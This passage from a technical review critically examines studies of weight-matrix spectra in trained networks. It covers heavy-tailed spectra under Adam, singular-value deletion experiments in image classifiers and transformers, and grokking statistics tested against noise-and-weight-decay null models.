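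Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, removed gradient noise by using the full training set at every step. A student network with 1,500 hidden units learned to imitate a teacher whose output depended on a single direction in a 1,000-dimensional input. They trained the first layer alone, then fitted the output layer. After one large Adam step, the first layer's spectrum had one outlier above the random bulk. With more steps, the bulk spread upwards and merged into a heavy tail.

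The time this took depended strongly on the learning rate, η. With Adam, the tail appeared after 10 steps at η = 1, 10,000 steps at η = 0.1, and about a million steps at η = 0.01. Gradient descent at η = 2,000 also produced a heavy tail within ten steps.

These rates look very large because the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1. In a standard layer with 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.032, so an ordinary Adam rate of 0.001 corresponds to roughly 0.03 in this experiment. That is between the rates that took 10,000 steps and a million steps. Kothapalli and colleagues also found heavy tails in two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, after ten full-batch Adam steps, but at a rate of 0.01, ten times the usual one.

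A heavy tail is therefore not a reliable sign of either gradient noise or good learning. For Adam learning rates from 0.01 to 1, heavier tails went with better generalization, but at rates above 100 the tails became heavier still without that benefit. The experiments don't show that Adam produces a heavy tail when there is nothing to learn, because the teacher always supplied a learnable direction and the first outlier tended to align with it.

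The tail's final exponent is also a poor guide to how the tail formed. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) points out that two runs can end with similar exponents even if the tail appears at step 5 in one and step 190 in the other. It models the delay before the tail appears as a power law in the size of the first spectral gap and the dimension. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves such a law for full-batch Adam in one solvable Gaussian model, but explicitly does not claim that Adam must produce heavy tails from arbitrary gradients.

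### A signal–noise study of language models

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, tried to separate learning from noise in two language models trained with AdamW. One was a 51-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the other was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Xu saved the weights every 200 steps, took ten successive weight changes at a time and computed the ten eigenvalues of their Gram matrix. Xu placed the boundary between signal and noise at the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values.

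If the changes were independent noise of equal strength in every weight, the eigenvalues would be almost identical. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) would be about 0.00025. Xu gives about 0.001, which is the full width of the Marchenko–Pastur range here. Among the eigenvalues classed as noise, the measured coefficient was 0.688 in the smaller model at step 2,000 and between 0.26 and 0.50 in GPT-2. Xu concludes that Adam's rescaling gives the noise a strong structure.

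The measurement rules out equal, independent noise, but it doesn't identify Adam as the cause. The study used only AdamW, and Xu lists SGD among the optimizers still to be tested. *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, a companion paper, estimates that noise shaped by Adam would spread the eigenvalues by only about 10^(−1.5), or 0.03. Independent noise would give a variation of 0.69 only if it were confined to about 23 equally strong directions among tens of millions. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* instead treats all ten eigenvalues as signal and the noise as negligible.

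The learning-rate schedule could explain part of the spread. The rate rose from zero over the first 1,500 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. Under Adam, noise moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate, so the 200-step changes differ in length even if their directions are unrelated. The schedule alone would give a variation of about 0.8 in a window from step 0 to 2,000, but only about 0.1 in one from step 2,000 to 4,000. It can't explain the spread in windows from GPT-2's later training, when the rate was constant.

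The spacing of the checkpoints probably matters more. Momentum gives neighbouring 200-step changes a cosine of only about 0.02. But directed motion accumulates faster than noise, so saving every 200 steps makes a weak average gradient much more visible. If that gradient turns slowly, neighbouring changes resemble each other more than distant ones, which spreads the eigenvalues. A cosine of 0.2 to 0.4 between neighbours would be enough to produce the variation in GPT-2. Some of the "noise" eigenvalues may therefore contain directed motion. Xu could check this by repeating the analysis with closer checkpoints.

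#### The earlier SGD comparison

An earlier study, Xu's *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), trained the same kind of 51-million-parameter model with both AdamW and SGD. It concluded that AdamW creates a dominant direction, or "backbone", that SGD lacks, but it does not report the eigenvalue variation for SGD. The SGD runs also barely learned, ending with validation losses of 5.1 and 8.1, compared with 1.6 for AdamW.

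Weight decay accounts for almost all the movement in those SGD runs. The measurements cover 25.2 million attention and feed-forward weights between steps 600 and 2,000. If these weights started with a standard deviation of 0.02, as is common for GPT-2 models, decay alone predicts the following displacements:

| Run | Predicted from decay alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | 40.4 | 40.2 |
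| SGD with momentum | 54.9 | 54.2 |

Clipping limited each gradient to a length of 1, so gradients could have contributed at most about 1.4 to the displacement of SGD without momentum. In the run with momentum, weight decay would have shrunk the initial weights to about 0.2% of their original size by step 2,000. This explains why that run's path was almost perfectly straight, with the first component holding 100% of the squared displacement, and why it then nearly stopped. The comparison therefore shows the effect of strong weight decay on a network that hardly trains, and doesn't isolate the effect of Adam's rescaling.

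AdamW moved the weights by 113.7 over the same interval. Under the same assumption about the initial weights, noise and decay alone would have moved them by about 130. The loss fell sharply during this time, so the network was certainly learning, but one could not tell this from its displacement.

#### Does the dominant direction exceed a random walk?

Xu took the displacements from initialization over the full 10,000 steps of an AdamW run, scaled each to length 1, and ran an uncentred PCA. The first two components held about 71.5% and 12% of the total, compared with 69% and 13% for a plain random walk treated the same way. Without the scaling, the first component held 79%, compared with 81% for a random walk.

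A noise-only AdamW run with this schedule and weight decay is a stricter comparison, because decay limits how far the walk spreads. Its first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance with scaling and 70% without. The measured shares are about ten percentage points higher, which may reflect directed motion, but most of the first component's share can arise without learning.

Xu's other evidence is that 200-step updates aligned with the dominant direction early in training, with cosines of 0.15 to 0.32, while single-batch gradients hardly did. A plain random walk produces the same contrast, because PCA computes the dominant direction from the updates themselves. In a walk of 50 segments, each segment has a cosine of up to 0.2 with that direction, while a single step has at most 0.014 because it is only a small part of its segment.

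Xu also lowered β₂ from 0.99 to 0.80, and the first component's share fell from 68.8% to 63.8%. At β₂ = 0 the share fell to 52.5%, and the displacement grew more than a thousandfold. The formula for v shows that Adam then divides by the size of the latest gradient alone, although Xu describes this setting as switching the normalization off. The step becomes very large whenever that gradient is close to zero, so the run is not a substitute for SGD. The smaller changes in β₂ show that Adam's settings affect the path, but they can change learning and noise at the same time.

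### Running the real optimizer on noise

The earlier noise-only baseline built from a network's own gradients relies on the noise at one checkpoint being representative. A better-matched baseline uses the noise from each training step. It starts with a second copy of the initial weights and the optimizer, with the same settings and schedule. At each step, the training program computes the real network's mini-batch gradient, multiplies the whole gradient by +1 or −1 with equal probability, and gives the result to the second optimizer. The real network trains normally, while the copy receives gradients that average to zero. The copy needs no gradient computations of its own, so the main overhead is memory.

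Changing the sign of a gradient doesn't change its square, so Adam's v and the effect of gradient clipping are the same in both runs. The random signs remove only the consistency of direction from one batch to the next. Several runs with different random signs would show how much any statistic varies by chance.

This baseline can be too noisy because the second moment of a gradient includes its average as well as its noise. If a weight's average gradient is as large as its noise, the copy's walk under Adam is √2 times too long. An alternative is to subtract the gradients of two independent batches at the same weights and divide by √2, which removes the average and keeps the noise covariance. The copy should then use the real run's v, since a v computed from the differences would be too small. This version needs a second gradient at every step.

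Random signs also destroy the cancellation of batch noise within an epoch, so the copy can move too far when training repeats its data. The loss pulls the real network back along steep directions but has no such effect on the copy, which may be the reason if the real run moves less than its copy. The gradients also come from a network that is learning, so an outlier in the copy's spectrum may reflect activations that training has already shaped.

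Neither of Xu's language-model studies reports such a run. For the 51-million-parameter model, a run with the same 200-step spacing would show how much the eigenvalues vary under the combined effect of noise, AdamW and the schedule. If the copies also reached 0.69, the spread would be no evidence of learning. If they stayed near 0.1 in the middle of training while the real run had a much wider spread, directed motion would be the more likely explanation. Repeating the test with SGD, at settings that let the model learn, would show how much of the difference depends on Adam. Muon would need its own copies, because on this model Xu found one dominant direction under Muon and two under AdamW.

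## Removing or replacing parts of the learned update

A singular value far above its noise baseline is statistically significant, because the null model rarely produces one that large, but it may still have no effect on what the network does. Suppose a layer's outputs go directly into layer normalization, which subtracts their mean. An update that adds the same amount to every output can have a very large outlier singular value, yet removing the update leaves the network's answers unchanged.

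A network can also depend on an update that random-matrix tests don't detect. In Thamm and colleagues' network whose weights barely changed during training, the second layer passed every random-matrix test, but restoring its initial weights lowered test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%.

Functional significance therefore needs a separate test. The researcher removes or replaces part of the weights, then remeasures accuracy or, for a language model, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token).

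### What deleting a singular value does

A weight matrix is a sum of components νᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, one for each singular value νᵢ. Setting νᵢ to zero changes the layer's output for an input x by −νᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ. Averaged over inputs, the squared length of this change is

νᵢ² · vᵢᵀΣ_x vᵢ

where Σ_x is again the average of xxᵀ. A singular value of 0.5 has a mean squared effect of 25 if the mean squared activation along its direction is 100. An outlier of 3 has an effect of only 9 if the mean squared activation there is 1. A small singular value can therefore matter more than a large one. The effect on the loss also depends on how strongly later layers respond to uᵢ.

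Most removal tests delete singular values by rank, or delete all those inside the Marchenko–Pastur range. Deleting the same number of singular values from different ranks can change the matrix by very different amounts. In a large square random matrix, the largest 10% of the singular values hold about 31% of the squared norm and the smallest 10% hold about 0.08%. Deleting the largest tenth therefore makes a change with about 20 times the norm, even though neither tenth contains anything learned. If deleting the largest singular values has the most effect in a removal test, the size of the change may be part of the reason.

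### Deletion in image classifiers

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, trained a fully connected network and a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10, then set singular values of their weight matrices to zero, starting with the smallest. The small AlexNet trained with correct labels could lose about 90% of the singular values in its second convolutional layer before training accuracy dropped sharply. Test accuracy also depended only on the largest singular values, in this network and in the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet and VGG19.

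With completely random labels, the same convolutional layer could lose only about 30%. Staats and colleagues conclude that networks store memorized labels mainly in intermediate singular values, although the corresponding singular vectors look random. If so, a random-matrix test would miss most of what the network memorized.

When 40% of the training labels were shuffled, deleting about 90% of the singular values in the fully connected network raised test accuracy by up to 2.5%. The researchers also shrank the outliers to correct for what noise adds to them. In a square matrix whose random singular values reach up to 2.0, this correction reduces a singular value of 2.3 to about 1.7, but one of 10 only to 9.9. Deleting and shrinking together raised accuracy by up to 6%. They chose how much to delete using 2,000 images and measured the gain on 8,000 others, so overfitting to the test images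 can't explain it. However, the gain disappeared in networks that trained for 500 epochs instead of 100, on a slower schedule. They suggest that learned structure and memorized labels had by then mixed across the spectrum.

Accuracy fell more on handwritten digits. Shmalo, Jenkins and Krupchytskyi (2023), in *Deep Learning Weight Pruning with RMT-SVD*, kept only the 20 largest of 784 singular values in the first layer of a two-layer network, and accuracy fell from 98% to 92%. Nishikawa and colleagues deleted the singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur range, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%. The error rate more than tripled, from 1.7% to 5.8%, so the components inside the random range clearly affected the output.

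Shmalo and colleagues also deleted singular values during training. Every three epochs, they removed the smallest 45% in each layer that fitted the Marchenko–Pastur law, provided this also reduced the number of weights. Test accuracy on digits peaked at 97.5%, against about 86% for an ordinary run. They found it better to keep some of the singular values inside the random range, since removing them all could stop the network from fitting the data. The gain does not show that the deleted components were harmful noise, because each deletion also replaced one layer with two smaller ones, which changes later training. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a network that performed poorly on this task.

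### Small singular values in transformers

In their later study of transformers, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix in Pythia-410m by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type, such as all the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity substantially for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, the rise became steadily smaller as they deleted groups of smaller singular values. Deletions from the attention-output matrices raised perplexity less overall.

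The up- and down-projection matrices did not follow this pattern. Deleting the smallest tenth of their spectrum did more damage than deleting groups from the middle. The size of the change cannot explain this, because the more harmful deletion changed the matrices less.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why small singular values matter here but not in the image classifiers:

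- **Shape.** Staats and colleagues point out that a square matrix starts with many singular values near zero, whereas a rectangular one starts with all of them well above zero. Training can then store information by lowering some of them. But the small AlexNet's convolutional layer was also rectangular, at 300 × 3,750 after reshaping, so shape alone is not enough.
- **Measurement.** Accuracy changes only when a different answer overtakes the top one, while perplexity responds to any shift in the probabilities. The tests on Pythia also changed every block at once, so small errors could add up.
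- **Task.** Thamm and colleagues leave open whether their picture of a few informative outliers holds beyond image classification. A language model probably has to store many rare facts, which may resemble memorizing random labels.

Measuring the loss in both kinds of network, one layer at a time, would remove the differences in measurement.

In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Deleting the smallest singular values before fine-tuning left final accuracy within the error bars of five runs, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values. This could reconcile two earlier results they cite: Hsu and colleagues found small singular values important after fine-tuning, whereas Sharma and colleagues improved models by removing them without further training.

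A simpler explanation for the BERT result is that fine-tuning could repair the damage from deletion only when the deletion came first. A more direct test would remove only the part of the fine-tuning update that lies along the small singular directions and leave the pretrained weights in place.

### Replacing the update

Deleting singular values of W removes parts of the initial weights as well as parts of the accumulated update ΔW. It may also fail to undo what training did. If training lowered a singular value from 1.0 to 0.5, undoing the change would mean raising it back to 1.0, whereas deletion lowers it further. To test the update itself, a researcher can keep W₀ and replace ΔW. Each replacement preserves different properties:

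| Replacement for ΔW in each layer | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, which restores the initial weights | Nothing of the update | The whole update |
| Gaussian noise with the same norm | Size | Entry values, spectrum and directions |
| The update's own entries in random order | Size and entry values | Arrangement, and usually the spectrum |
| The same singular values with random singular vectors | Size and spectrum | Directions |

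Readers need the first row to interpret the others, because noise can itself do damage, as Altaf's random update to Qwen3-0.6B did. If a network does worse with a noise update than with no update, part of its loss comes from the added noise rather than the missing learned update.

Noise with the same norm as the update can also change the output much less. In a layer with m inputs, if Gaussian noise has the norm of ΔW, the squared change in the output for an input x averages ‖ΔW‖²‖x‖²/m. If an update has a single nonzero singular value and its right singular vector is aligned with x, the squared change is ‖ΔW‖²‖x‖². With 1,000 inputs, such an update moves the output about 32 times as far as the noise does. A network could therefore tolerate the noise simply because its outputs barely change. A second comparison should scale the noise until it changes the outputs on real data as much as the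 update does.

Putting the entries in random order is a strict test, because a network can learn just by rearranging its weights. *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators* (2024) studies networks that learn only by permuting their fixed initial weights, and one of them learned to approximate a sine wave. A histogram of all its weights would be the same before and after training. *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020) also trains networks by permuting their weights. Its method worked poorly when it started from shuffled Adam-trained weights, possibly because Adam had fitted the values too closely to their original positions.

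### Perturbing weights early in training

Replacing part of the learned update can also affect how well a network learns afterwards. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested this in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, mainly with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They trained the network fully, pruned the smallest 20% of its weights and reset the rest to their values at an early step, then repeated the process to get smaller and smaller networks. Networks reset to step 500 could match the full network's accuracy of 91.5% with 16.8% of the weights. Networks reset to initialization did worse, so the first 500 steps had changed the weights in a useful way.

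They then perturbed the weights before training the pruned networks again. The table shows the results for step 500.

| Change to the weights | Standard deviation of the change | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle across the whole network | 0.144 | No better than from initialization |
| Shuffle within each layer | 0.143 | No better than from initialization |
| Shuffle within each filter | 0.092 | Slightly better than the wider shuffles |
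| Shuffle within each filter, among weights of the same sign | 0.049 | Much better than the ordinary filter shuffle |
| Restore initial magnitudes, keep signs | 0.042 | As low as from initialization |
| Restore initial signs, keep magnitudes | 0.033 | Much better than from initialization |

The networks also tolerated Gaussian noise of 0.5 to 1 times the standard deviation of each layer's initial weights. At step 2,000 they were more robust, keeping some of the benefit even at twice that standard deviation.

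Larger changes generally lowered final accuracy more. Across the perturbations, the correlation between the size of the change and final accuracy was −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000, so size accounts for about half of the variation. The tests that mixed signs and magnitudes from different steps fitted this pattern least well, because their changes were similar in size but produced considerably different accuracies. Frankle and colleagues conclude that added noise alone does not explain the effects.

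The shuffles did not isolate the update, because they also rearranged the initial weights. Based on the last two rows of the table, undoing all 500 steps would have changed the weights by only about 0.05, roughly a third as much as shuffling within layers. Shuffling may also do harm by breaking the match between the weights and the pruning pattern, which came from the original run. Keeping W₀ and permuting only W₅₀₀ − W₀ would show whether the arrangement of the update matters.

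Frankle and colleagues also replaced the first 500 steps with training on a different task. Training on random labels for up to ten epochs gave no improvement over initialization, and training for longer made the results worse. Training for forty epochs to predict how far an image had been rotated worked about as well as the original 500 steps, which took only 1.25 epochs. The useful early change therefore doesn't require the labels of the final task, although they make it much faster.

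### Dependence on weights that never learned

If deleting a component harms a network, that shows the network depends on the component, but not that training put anything there. Staats and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks on CIFAR-10. One, with every layer trained, reached 53.5% accuracy. The other, with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values, reached 46%. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until they had removed 80% of the singular values' sum. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to random guessing. Its later layers had adapted to the details of a fixed random transformation and could not work without them.

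This weakens the earlier evidence that intermediate singular values store memorized labels. A network that fits random labels may classify each example by only a narrow margin, so a small change to its weights could cause errors. One could check this by adding random perturbations to the weights, the same size as the deleted part. If they lower training accuracy just as much, the network is fragile in general, and the deletion is only weak evidence of where it stores the labels.

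A deletion that does no harm is also hard to interpret, because information can be spread over many components. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 10 units, and 100 components contribute 0.1 each. Deleting any ten leaves a lead of 9 and changes no answers, but deleting all 100 removes the lead. Deleting one tenth of the spectrum at a time would therefore suggest that none of the components matters. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by deleting growing groups in several different orders and recording the loss as well as the accuracy.

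Further training after a deletion lets the other layers adapt. If accuracy recovers, the network can do without the deleted component, though it may have relied on that component before. Some grokking experiments instead project a direction out of the gradients throughout training, which tests whether the network needs that direction to learn.

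## Grokking runs tested against noise baselines

In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalizes, so a statistic that changes only when test accuracy rises is a better candidate for a sign of generalization than one that changes during memorization. Xu made the most detailed measurements, using transformers with about 290,000 weights that learned arithmetic modulo 97. Each network received two numbers from 0 to 96 and had to predict the remainder after dividing the result of an operation on them by 97. Xu trained the networks on half of the 9,409 possible pairs.

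Xu trained networks on six operations, with a weight decay coefficient of 1 or 0 and three random seeds per setting, for a total of 36 runs. All runs used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512. With weight decay, the networks learned a + b, a − b, a × b and a² + b², reaching 90% test accuracy after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps. On a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab they never exceeded 78%. Runs ended soon after test accuracy passed 98%, or after at most 200,000 steps.

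### The PC1 share and its null model

The first principal component (PC1) explained 68–83% of the variance in the attention weights' trajectories. In Xu's results section this range applies to the grokking runs, but in the abstract it applies to all 36 conditions. If the abstract is right, PC1's share of the variance does not distinguish the networks that generalized from those that didn't.

A centred random walk has a PC1 share of 61%, so the measured shares are only 7 to 22 percentage points higher. Xu reports them as 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk null. The modular-arithmetic paper does not explain how Xu built that null. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, which extends the work to other tasks, describes a null made of synthetic trajectories with the same step lengths as the real run but random directions. The description does not mention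 momentum or weight decay.

The number of standard deviations depends heavily on how many dimensions the simulated walk has. The PC1 share of an equal-step walk in the 16,384 dimensions of one attention matrix varies by only about 0.3 points, which would put Xu's shares 25 to 77 standard deviations above the mean. The reported 5 to 20 standard deviations would fit a walk in roughly 1,000 dimensions. A large z-score here mainly reflects how little the PC1 share varies between high-dimensional walks.

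Leaving out momentum matters little, because Xu saved the weights every 100 steps and momentum correlates updates over only about ten steps. Weight decay matters far more, because under strong decay a free random walk is the wrong default, although *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, calls a random walk the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory.

A better null model combines AdamW's noise with the decay of the initial weights. Suppose the weights of a 128 × 128 matrix start with a standard deviation of 0.0625. The largest singular value of such a random matrix averages 1.39, the same value Xu reports at initialization for a query matrix of this size in another task. Over 2,900 steps, decay and independent noise of full Adam strength (η√t per weight after t steps, before decay) would give a PC1 share of about 65%, or about 85% if the noise were half as large. Weaker noise is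 plausible because an epoch has only about nine batches, and much of their noise cancels.

The measured range of 68–83% therefore lies within what noise and decay can produce without learning. Xu also trained networks with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, which took about 570,000 steps to learn addition. For these slower runs, the null model at full noise strength predicts a higher share than for the faster ones, about 76%, but Xu found a lower one.

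### Dyck and SCAN

*Early-Warning Signals* covers two more tasks. In Dyck, a transformer with about 150,000 weights reads a sequence of parentheses and predicts the nesting depth at each position. In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million weights translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The training sets contained 50 examples for Dyck and 2,048 for SCAN.

Xu recomputed the PC1 share as each run got longer. In one Dyck run, the share peaked at about 87% at step 600, well before grokking at step 2,900, and later fell to about 52%. On SCAN, the share kept rising during and after grokking. Xu suggests that the SCAN network may first consolidate its encoder, the part that reads the command.

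A simpler explanation is that the learning rates differed. Xu measured PC1 at a learning rate of 0.001 on Dyck and 0.0001 on SCAN, so decay acted ten times as slowly on SCAN. The next table gives the PC1 share expected under the noise-and-decay model at the Dyck settings.

| Steps since the start | Noise at full Adam strength | Noise at half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 73% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 90% |
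| 2,900 | 65% | 85% |
| 20,000 | 21% | 47% |

At first the initial weights shrink along a straight line, which raises the PC1 share. Once they have mostly disappeared, the noise spreads the path over more directions and the share falls. With half-strength noise, the model comes close to both the early peak and the late value on Dyck. On SCAN, the model's peak would come at 10,000 steps or later, after those networks had grokked at about 7,000. The model reproduces the difference in timing even though it contains no task. Running Dyck and SCAN at the same learning rate would test this explanation.

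Without weight decay, PC1 held only 15–30% of the variance on the two tasks, far below the 61% of a free random walk. The weights must have partly retraced their path. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process on its plateau would give such shares in a 20,000-step Dyck run if it pulled the weights back within about 1,500 to 3,800 steps. The slope of the loss could supply that pull. Alternatively, the optimizer may have moved the weights back and forth with little gradient noise, since a batch of ordinary size can hold all 50 Dyck examples. PC1's share alone can't distinguish these explanations or show how far the weights moved.

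*Early-Warning Signals* presents the contrast with the 70–90% found under weight decay as specific to grokking. But every control on these two tasks also lacked weight decay, so that could have caused the contrast. The paper says modular arithmetic showed the same pattern, but the earlier paper reports moderately high shares without decay.

*Early-Warning Signals* reports that the shares exceeded the null's mean by more than three standard deviations for all weight matrices in the deepest layer. It also reports shares of 40–60% for feed-forward matrices, which are below the mean for an equal-step random walk. Both results can hold only if very uneven steps lowered the null's mean.

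### The gap between recent updates

Xu's other main statistic comes from the Gram matrix of recent updates. For a window of ten successive changes in the weights, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, it is

g₂₃ = σ₂² − σ₃²

In the modular-arithmetic runs that grokked, this gap peaked during memorization and then shrank by a factor of 15 to 111 before test accuracy rose. On addition, the average gap fell from 14.6 to 0.56.

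Because g₂₃ is a difference of squares, it depends on the size of the updates as well as their arrangement. If every update became 6.3 times shorter, the gap would shrink by a factor of 40, which equals the average decline, but the shape of the spectrum would not change. Dividing g₂₃ by the sum of all ten squared singular values would remove this effect.

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) reports the result for all 36 runs, this time with windows of 20 updates.

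| Operations | Weight decay | Runs in which the gap shrank | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that grok | 1 | 12 of 12 | 40 |
| The four that grok | 0 | 0 of 12 | 1.2 |
| The other two | 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.5 |
| The other two | 0 | 0 of 6 | 1.1 |

The gap therefore shrank in 12 of 12 grokking runs and 1 of 24 others. But 18 of those 24 had no weight decay, so they differ from the grokking runs in more than their failure to generalize. The remaining six, which had weight decay and were trained on the other two operations, are a better control. If each run is treated as independent, a difference as large as 12 of 12 against 1 of 6 would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.0007. But the runs come from only six operations. Even if the gap shrank for all four operations that grok and for neither of the other two, the probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in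 15.

Xu's papers give conflicting accounts of the one exception. *Functional Modes* places it at step 41,700 of a run with weight decay, on an operation that does not grok. The original modular-arithmetic paper gives the same step, but for a run without weight decay on one of the four operations that normally grok, and calls it a late grokking event. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* also counts one run without weight decay as the exception.

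The exception supports a link between the gap and grokking if the network generalized late without decay, but it is a false positive if an operation never generalized and its gap shrank anyway. The table does not show which happened. Its six runs average a factor of 1.5, so none of them can have reached 15, the smallest decline in the grokking runs.

On Dyck and SCAN, the gap shrank by a factor of 4.5 to 50 in all six grokking runs, measured over windows of only three or five updates. None of the six controls grokked, but all were trained without weight decay. Xu also defines the decline by the gap at the grokking step, so a control has no natural step at which to measure its final gap.

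The evidence for the gap comes from single-author preprints on small networks, and no other group appears to have repeated the measurements. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* tests a related spectral measure in two-layer networks, but Xu wrote that paper too.

### What the leading directions change

*Functional Modes* looks for learned structure more directly, by moving a trained network along one of its leading update directions and measuring how its internal activations change for every input pair (a, b). Xu shifted the attention weights by 0.5% of their norm, averaged the squared changes over pairs with the same value of a + b modulo 97, and computed the frequencies in the resulting curve.

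A single frequency dominated for addition, and also for multiplication after Xu reordered the remainders so that multiplying them became adding. Subtraction needed about three frequencies, and no simple set of frequencies fitted a² + b². The directions were spread across the network. The largest share for any attention head was 0.14, barely above the 0.125 expected if all eight heads contributed equally.

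In an untrained network, a shift along a noise-driven direction should not produce a response concentrated at frequencies of a + b. But the response also depends on what the network has already learned. If weight decay sets the leading direction, a shift along it mostly rescales the existing weights, and if the network already computes with one frequency, that frequency could appear in the response. Repeating the test along the current weight vector would show whether the recent updates contain more than this rescaling.

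### Gradient and weight decay along the leading direction

Each AdamW update is the sum of an Adam step and a decay step, so the two causes can be separated exactly. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, projected both steps onto the leading direction of five recent changes in the attention weights. The table shows the share of squared movement along that direction that came from the gradient.

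| Task | Before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

At grokking, weight decay therefore supplied about 95% and 99.8% of this movement. Xu describes a lasting change from learning to compression. This fits SCAN but not Dyck, where the gradient later dominated again. For modular arithmetic, Xu gives no percentages and describes the gradient's late share only as "high".

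In a run with only noise and decay, decay would also dominate the leading direction at first, because it pushes the weights towards zero at every step while noise pushes them in unrelated directions. At the Dyck settings, with changes over 200 steps, decay would supply about 74% of the movement in the first 1,000 steps at full noise strength and 98% at half strength. The gradient's dominance before grokking is therefore the clearer departure from the baseline, and suggests that the average gradient was moving the weights in a consistent direction. When decay takes over, that motion has weakened relative to decay, so a sharp transition in the updates need not mean that new features are growing.

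The late rise in the gradient's share of weight movement on Dyck need not mean new learning either, because Xu's split does not separate the average gradient from gradient noise. Once the initial weights have decayed, noise and weight decay roughly balance, and the gradient's share can rise again.

*Lifecycle* also tested whether the network depends on these directions. Removing the two leading directions from the attention weights of the Dyck network lowered accuracy by 0.26 to 0.62, while removing two random directions had almost no effect. But shifting the weights slightly along the leading direction hardly changed the output. Xu concludes that the direction's orientation matters but displacement along it does not.

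The size of the change could explain both results. If weight decay dominates the leading direction, that direction probably overlaps heavily with the weight vector, so removing it deletes a substantial part of the weights. Removing two random directions from the 131,072-dimensional space deletes only about 0.0015% of the weights' squared norm. A fair control would remove an equally large part of the weights along other directions.

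The most informative experiment in *Lifecycle* changed the weight decay after the Dyck network had generalized. With decay switched off, the weight norm reached 40.4, compared with 15.3 under the original decay, while test accuracy was 97.3% instead of 98.2%. The network no longer needed decay to keep what it had learned, and its weights could move a long way with little effect on accuracy.

A linear readout of the network's internal activations explained 99% of the variation in nesting depth without decay and 85% with it. A small neural network used as the readout explained 99% in both cases, so the large movement changed how the network encoded depth but removed almost none of the information.

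### Restricting the gradient to the trajectory's directions

To test whether the principal directions matter for grokking, Xu intervened in the modular-arithmetic runs from step 500, after memorization. A first run supplied 16 directions, two for each of the eight attention matrices. In a new run, Xu kept the part of the gradient g along those directions, g∥, and reduced the rest, g⊥:

g → g∥ + (1 − s)g⊥

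With s = 0.75, partial restriction using the principal directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, or 20–25%. Using 16 random directions instead changed the time to grokking by less than 50 steps. With s = 1, neither version grokked. Xu tested s = 1 with the principal directions in 12 runs across the four operations.

Xu's experiment always keeps the principal directions and weakens the others, so it shows that grokking needs movement outside the principal directions. Xu instead infers that grokking requires access to specific learned directions. Testing whether the principal directions are necessary would require removing g∥ and keeping g⊥.

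The random control is also weak, because it would have little effect regardless of what grokking requires. Sixteen random directions contain only about 0.006% of the squared gradient on average, so partial restriction multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 1 − s, and Adam's rescaling cancels this constant factor. With the principal directions, s = 0.75 makes their part of the gradient four times as large relative to the rest, which Adam doesn't cancel. A better control would use other directions that contain an equally large part of the gradient.

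Full restriction (s = 1) removes the gradient from the embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer, because the principal directions contain only attention weights. If weight decay still applies to those layers, their weights keep shrinking, which could prevent generalization by itself. On Dyck and SCAN, a similar projection delayed grokking but did not prevent it. The onset moved from about 2,900 steps to 4,500 on Dyck, and from 9,500–17,500 steps to 28,500 on SCAN.

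Xu also tried adding movement instead of restricting it, by kicking the weights in random directions every 50 steps. This did not change the time to grok modular addition, but the kicks may have been too small to matter. Xu set them at up to 500 times the "gradient step norm". If this means the learning rate times the length of the gradient, which Xu clipped at 1, the largest kick is 0.5, while a noise-driven Adam step in a network of this size is about 0.12 long. After memorization the gradients are probably far below the clipping limit, which would make the kicks much smaller than 0.5.

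Acharya and Dhakal's full-batch networks still grokked on modular addition, so grokking does not require mini-batch noise. They also report that SGD with added Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions did not grok, and conclude that the noise needs the directional structure that AdamW gives it. However, this comparison changed both the optimizer and the noise. They ran it on addition modulo 23 and 67, although under AdamW the grokking delay was longest at modulo 41 and had vanished by 67.

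### Outliers after shuffling the weights

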